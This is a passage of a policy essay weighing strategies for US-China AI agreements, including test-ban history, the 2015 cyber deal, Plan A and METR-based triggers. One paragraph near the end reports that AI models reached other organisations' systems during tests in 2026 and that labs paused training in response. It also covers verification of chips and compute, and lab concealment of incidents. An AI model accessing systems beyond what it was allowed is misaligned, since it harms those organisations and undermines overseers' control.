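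When the Americans began meeting Velikhov in 1983, they did not know that he belonged to the circle around Gorbachev, according to Physics Today (2013). They were lucky to have met him, but they did so only because they had kept talking during some of the worst years of the Cold War. This is a good argument for regular, inexpensive contact even when no agreement is in sight.

Successful exchanges are also easier to remember. Suppose rivals hold 100 technical exchanges, and ten lead to an agreement. If historians write about nine of the successes and only nine of the 90 failures, a reader will conclude that half of all exchanges lead to an agreement, when only one in ten does. Participants wrote several of the best accounts of the test ban. Von Hippel and colleagues say they hope to inspire younger scientists, which gives them a reason to choose encouraging examples. Their account is most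 reliable where other records confirm it, as with the House vote and the uranium sales.

Governments also controlled nearly everything that mattered in these cases. Gorbachev could open a test site, and the two presidents could order their laboratories to cooperate, but no American official can simply invite Chinese engineers into a private company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Because seismic waves cross borders, Norwegian scientists could monitor Soviet tests without asking Moscow, while testing an unreleased AI model requires the developer's permission. The Group of Scientific Experts also had 17 years to prepare before negotiations began, far longer than a generation of AI models lasts.

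## The alternatives: leaders first, binding limits, or no deal

Few people expect AI to leave as much time to prepare as the seismologists had. Some critics of the bottom-up approach therefore want leaders to act first, and some want binding limits within a few years. Others conclude that the United States is safer with no agreement, or a very narrow one.

### Leaders first

An American official who explains to Chinese counterparts how the government tests a model takes a personal risk. Hardly anyone will notice if the exchange goes well, but if Congress later decides that it helped Beijing, the official will have to defend it. Few people were willing to defend the exchanges between weapons laboratories in the 1990s. A Chinese official has even less protection. However often they meet, both are safest saying nothing unless their presidents have told them to talk.

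Kimmel, who favours working groups, accepts this part of the argument and says that signals from leaders give officials "top-cover" for practical work. Kyle Chan insists on approval from the top for the same reason. Only a president can overrule an intelligence agency that refuses to let other departments share its information.

The reply is that officials need more than their leaders' permission. Both presidents approved the incident channel in September 2026, but it still has no named office to run it.

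The 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping against hacking for commercial gain is a good test, because FireEye, an American security company, was counting break-ins before and after it. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. FireEye found that between early 2013 and mid-2016 these groups broke into 262 networks, 182 of which belonged to organisations in the United States.

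| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2013 | FireEye's Mandiant unit publicly blames a Chinese military unit for years of corporate theft |
| April 2014 | Researchers count more than 70 intrusions in the month |
| May 2014 | The United States indicts five Chinese military officers for hacking companies |
| Mid-2014 | Intrusions begin to fall |
| April 2015 | Obama authorises sanctions for serious hacking |
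| Summer 2015 | Intrusions fall sharply again |
| 25 September 2015 | Obama and Xi announce the agreement |
| Autumn 2015 to mid-2016 | Fewer than ten active intrusions a month |

Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that the fall was 90 percent over two years and that China seemed to be keeping its promise. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who had been sceptical of the agreement, acknowledged the drop but pointed out in *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts* (2016) that most of it came before the agreement.

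FireEye attributed the decline to causes including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hacking and pressure from Washington. Goldsmith thought Xi's own interests mattered most. Xi was bringing military hackers under central control and punishing officers who used state resources for themselves, and American accusations helped by showing him what some of them were doing. Others gave Washington more credit. MIT Technology Review's *The decline in Chinese cyberattacks* reports that some members of the Obama administration saw the figures as proof that their approach had worked, and that John Carlin, a former senior prosecutor, emphasised the 2014 indictments. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, cited the indictments and his own company's 2013 report, which he had an interest in praising.

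The timing does not rule out an effect from the agreement. According to NDTV's *Chinese economic cyber espionage plummets in the US*, the steepest drop came in the summer of 2015, as the two governments prepared for the summit. A government may well start honoring a commitment shortly before announcing it. FireEye suggested that Beijing may instead have wanted to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit.

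The measurements have weaknesses too. FireEye could count only the intrusions it learned about through its customers and investigations. It found 262 intrusions in 40 months, so a month with 70 active ones must include many that had begun earlier. Part of the decline could therefore reflect companies removing intruders sooner rather than hackers breaking in less often. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) compares 13 active groups after the agreement with the 60 to 70 that researchers tracked in 2013. That comparison exaggerates the change because the 13 include only groups that attacked companies in the United States, Europe and Japan, while other Chinese groups were attacking targets in Russia and the Asia-Pacific.

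FireEye's figures also end nine months after the agreement, so they cannot show how long any restraint lasted. The agreement allowed break-ins for military purposes but not commercial ones, so even a confirmed break-in did not prove a violation. One group collected files on navigation software from an American technology company, and those files could have served either purpose.

The case gives leaders-first advocates some support. Obama had made a credible threat a week before the visit, when he said he was preparing measures that would put "significant strains" on the relationship, and Xi had his own reasons to rein in his hackers. An AI pledge might work under similar conditions. The closest match would be a promise to stop distillation through fraudulent accounts, because American companies can count suspicious accounts on their own services, much as FireEye counted intrusions on its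 customers' networks. A promise to limit training would be harder to monitor because a training run in China leaves no trace on an American network.

### Binding limits soon

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the case for moving faster to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. He told the council that AI might amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one or two years, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*. Roytburg sets out the order he proposed:

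1. Countries make small agreements that all of them could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.
2. Governments build systems to verify each other's commitments.
3. They set up a global system for alerts about AI incidents.

*Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that he also wanted common standards for testing models and for dealing with misuse and loss of control.

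Starting with biological weapons makes political sense, because most countries have already renounced them. But the ban would come before any means of checking it. A state laboratory could run a downloaded model on a few machines without foreign inspectors knowing. Governments could more easily check a ban on releasing models that help with such weapons, at least for open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. Testing a closed model would require the developer's cooperation. The alert system, which Amodei put last, needs the least verification of the three, and Washington and Beijing have already agreed to a two-country version.

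The American response at the meeting was discouraging. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create a new global structure. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said Britain would use its leadership of the G20 in 2027 to seek a single set of global safety standards.

Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress proposed a more gradual route to limits. It borrowed the phrase "pace the frontier" from an open letter signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies. The signatories asked the US government to support international efforts to slow the automation of AI development, but did not say how. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. The think tank suggested five steps, and the two governments have made partial progress on some of them.

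| Proposed step | What the governments would need to verify | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | Only that the line works | Agreed in principle |
| A definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require slowing down | Nothing for the wording. Applying it would take model tests and incident reports | No public definition |
| A regular working group on pacing, with officials, scientists, companies and safety groups | Nothing | A dialogue agreed, with no public list of members |
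| A joint declaration that research on alignment (making AI act as people intend) and control should be public | Whether either side is withholding results, which is hard to tell | None |
| A joint statement by the presidents on misalignment and loss of control | Nothing | Separate texts on AI, with no commitment to slow down |

The second step matters most because it would turn a conversation into a conditional promise. Governments can agree on the wording without inspections, but if they later decided that a threat had arisen and agreed to slow down, each would need to know that the other's data centres had slowed down. The Center for American Progress leaves the means of slowing down to the working group, which would also explore a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

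### Plan A

The most detailed plan for binding limits is Plan A in *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kimmel notes that the plan includes declarations of computing power and a pause in training by 2029. Companies would resume training in the early 2030s under a shared ceiling on capabilities, which both countries would raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, development would stop at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans, and those models would work on alignment. Around 2040, if researchers were certain that the models were safe, governments would give them some powers, including control over nuclear weapons.

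Such a plan needs far more verification than anything Amodei or the Center for American Progress proposed. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario, explains the main steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips and find the existing ones. Each would then move nearly all its chips into licensed data centres that the other could audit. During the pause, inspectors would use what *A short summary of AI 2040* calls "inference-only verification" to confirm that data centres were running existing models and not training new ones. Afterwards, companies would have to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, though not the weights.

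The forecasters estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten are less optimistic and expect about 5 percent to stay missing. Even 1.5 percent of the chips Epoch AI counted is about 300,000. If each matched an H100 and one developer used them all together, they would complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about ten days.

Plan A could still work in that case, because it does not rely on stopping every secret run. The forecasters calculate that a hidden project of this size would need more than a decade to build an AI powerful enough to give its owner a decisive advantage. This is one reason they want to resume training after a few years instead of stopping permanently. They also expect any agreement to collapse eventually, as New START did.

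Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a stricter version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous AI research, halting dangerous progress until development could continue safely. People could keep using current models. Inspectors would have to monitor researchers as well as chips, and could not assume the agreement would end before a hidden project caught up.

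Critics doubt that the checks for Plan A will be ready. Alexander, who has recommended grants to organisations working on them, expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that the project's own assessment lists core work that is behind schedule or has not started. He adds that the agreement would still require trust, contrary to its supporters' hopes, because each country would have to rely on inspectors, declarations and rules of evidence.

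Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the plan explains in detail how to make computing power visible but not how to make decisions. If Washington wanted to raise the capability ceiling and Beijing did not, the plan would not settle who prevailed. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that a bad pause could use up the political will for a better one, and that companies might keep adding chips during the pause and then race faster when it ended.

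The forecasters and Kimmel disagree about whether China would want such a deal. Alexander argues that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. Kimmel thinks Beijing may see the offer as covert containment, and points out that China is building up its nuclear forces instead of negotiating limits while it is behind. His objection is strongest against a plain freeze, which would keep China behind. Plan A partly answers this by sharing algorithms and raising the ceiling for both countries together, but that makes it harder to win support for the plan in Washington, because the United States would give up its lead.

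Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, now favours a less ambitious start. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. One interim rule would require companies to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 20 percent for research. Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. If he is right, the United States would lose less by acting alone than opponents of a pause expect.

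### No deal, or only a narrow one

Opponents of an agreement mainly argue that talks help China delay, that neither country would pause anyway, and that an American lead protects people better than Chinese promises.

Talks delay American measures only if the United States agrees to wait, and in November 2026 it tightened its chip rules three days before the presidents met. A government can also set a date by which talks must produce something specific, such as a named duty office, and leave if they do not.

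The second argument has more evidence, since neither government has publicly offered a pause. The Center for American Progress notes that a Chinese offer to pause might remove Bessent's reason for ruling one out. It might still leave American policy unchanged. Washington could privately ask Beijing what would make it slow down at little risk, although the Chinese side could take the question as a sign of American anxiety.

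Critics sometimes underrate the case for relying on a lead. A country a year ahead could spend six months making its models safer and still be in front, without needing anyone's permission or an inspector, but a three-month lead would be too short for this. In May, Anthropic made a related argument for tighter export controls. According to Fudan University, the company warned that distillation, computing power rented abroad and loopholes in the controls could help Chinese laboratories narrow the gap to a few months.

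However, a national lead does not give any one company time to slow down. If Anthropic spends six months on safety, OpenAI may overtake it, so Washington would need domestic rules to make companies use the lead for safety work. Some companies say they would slow down anyway, though their promises do not bind competitors. Amodei told the Security Council that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary, and OpenAI's chief, Sam Altman, said his company had slowed down before and would again.

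A lead also does not prevent an accident in a Chinese laboratory. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* makes this point against Amodei's wider strategy, which it describes as relying on a closed group of democratic states. It argues that a biological weapon or a runaway model would threaten countries inside and outside the group, and that excluding much of the world would weaken verification and legitimacy.

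Chris McGuire is a hawk on chips but still supports some agreements with China. McGuire wants export controls to keep the US lead over China as large as possible, but also wants safety agreements that would put some limits on China's AI development and what Brookings quotes as "modest constraints" on American capabilities. McGuire therefore wants more from the talks than MacCarthy and Schonander do, while offering China less on chips.

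The trust game shows why this combination could be hard to achieve. With a large lead, the United States would lose less if China cheated. If that raises the American payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 0.5, the level of trust Washington needs falls from 1/2 to 1/3. But China, in a weaker position, would lose more if the United States cheated. If its payoff for restraining alone falls to −1, Beijing needs to be more than 2/3 confident that Washington will restrain itself too. Export controls could therefore make an agreement safer for the United States while making China less willing to sign.

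Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, gives a different reply to those who want no talks at all. As Chow reports, she told an Asia Society audience in July that Americans learn by talking where China is going with AI and what has succeeded or failed. She also said that cutting off contact would make it harder to understand where China is vulnerable, "much less how to exploit it".

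Chu has relevant experience, and her argument holds even if the talks never lead to an agreement. But Chinese officials learn about American progress in the same meetings, so the United States gains an advantage only if it learns more than it reveals.

### Can diplomacy keep up?

All of these strategies except avoiding a deal need governments to act before the technology makes their discussions outdated. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

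Data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, can help estimate the problem. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, most of which involve software. At that rate, they grow by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) over *m* months.

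| Time between meetings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times |
| 24 months | About 100 times |

If delegates at one annual meeting discussed models that could do a day's work, on the current trend they would face models that could do two working weeks' work by the next. A tenfold increase in time horizon does not make a model ten times as dangerous, and the trend may not last. But a definition of a dangerous model based on last year's capabilities would soon be useless.

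Meeting every month would help experts keep their definitions and tests up to date. MacCarthy and Schonander also suggest a commitment to make contact between meetings when something urgent happens. But more meetings would not make governments decide faster. If a rule took 18 months to go from first draft to taking effect, time horizons would grow 32-fold in the meantime, however often the experts met.

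Prepared drafts could shorten that delay. Alexander says the AI Futures Project published Plan A partly because political change tends to come in crises, when people with a plausible plan ready have the most influence. American and Chinese officials could write an emergency agreement in advance and leave the numbers blank. It might say what both countries would stop, for how long, and which records they would exchange. A technical group could update the proposed numbers every month, so that leaders in a crisis would only have to approve a text, not write one. The test ban seismologists' design was useful in the 1990s for much the same reason.

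Officials may be reluctant to write such a draft, because a leaked version would look like a concession. The draft could also address the wrong crisis. One about cyberattacks would not help much if the emergency were a model that could design a pathogen.

Governments could go further and promise to act when a particular event occurs. The trigger would have to come early enough to leave time for a response. Suppose, for illustration, that experts think models become dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month's work, and that governments need six months to put monitoring in place. Time horizons grow 3.2-fold in six months, so the trigger should be no higher than 50 hours. If evaluators can measure only public models, and developers' unreleased models are three months ahead, the trigger should be about 28 hours. METR already estimates that the best public models have time horizons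 of up to 27 hours.

An incident could be the trigger instead. In the summer of 2026, besides OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had reached other organisations' systems during tests. The Center for American Progress says both companies paused training on new models and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. An agreement between governments could require a similar response, perhaps a 30-day pause for the model involved and an exchange of technical findings.

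Such a trigger would depend on laboratories reporting their accidents honestly. The public knows about these incidents mainly because American companies disclosed them, and a laboratory that hid an accident would not have to pause. The agreement would need to penalize concealment more than disclosure, for example by requiring a longer pause if someone else discovered the incident first. It would also need to define the trigger narrowly. Developers test models constantly, and if harmless breaches set off a pause every few weeks, both governments would soon ignore the rule.

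### Which strategies fit together

Several of these strategies can run at the same time. Leaders can authorize officials to talk, and a working group can supply the definitions that the leaders' declarations lack, as the Center for American Progress proposes. McGuire's export controls and narrow safety talks can also coexist, at least while the talks involve no limits on computing power. Research on verification is useful to nearly everyone, since a method for locating chips would help enforce export controls even if the two countries never signed an AI agreement. Kokotajlo and Sheehan both want the United States to act at home first, although Sheehan does not make safety measures depend on China matching them.

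The sharpest conflict is over the American lead. The United States cannot keep China as far behind as possible while also agreeing that both countries will raise a capability ceiling at the same rate and share algorithms. It could offer to relax export controls in return for inspections, but that would give up some of the lead McGuire wants to protect and bring chips into the AI talks, which MacCarthy and Schonander advise against.

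The proposals also conflict over secrecy. The Center for American Progress asks countries to publish research on alignment and control, which a government can do while keeping its best training methods private. Plan A would require companies to publish their algorithms as well. Using talks to look for China's weaknesses conflicts with both, since it would make Chinese experts less open.

People also disagree about how much time there is. Someone who expects AI to match a country of geniuses within two years will think years of confidence-building would waste the last chance to agree on limits. Someone who expects it to take decades will worry that demanding limits now would confirm Beijing's suspicions and end useful talks. Joint work on verification could suit both for a while, but they would disagree again once the tools were ready and somebody had to decide whether to use them.
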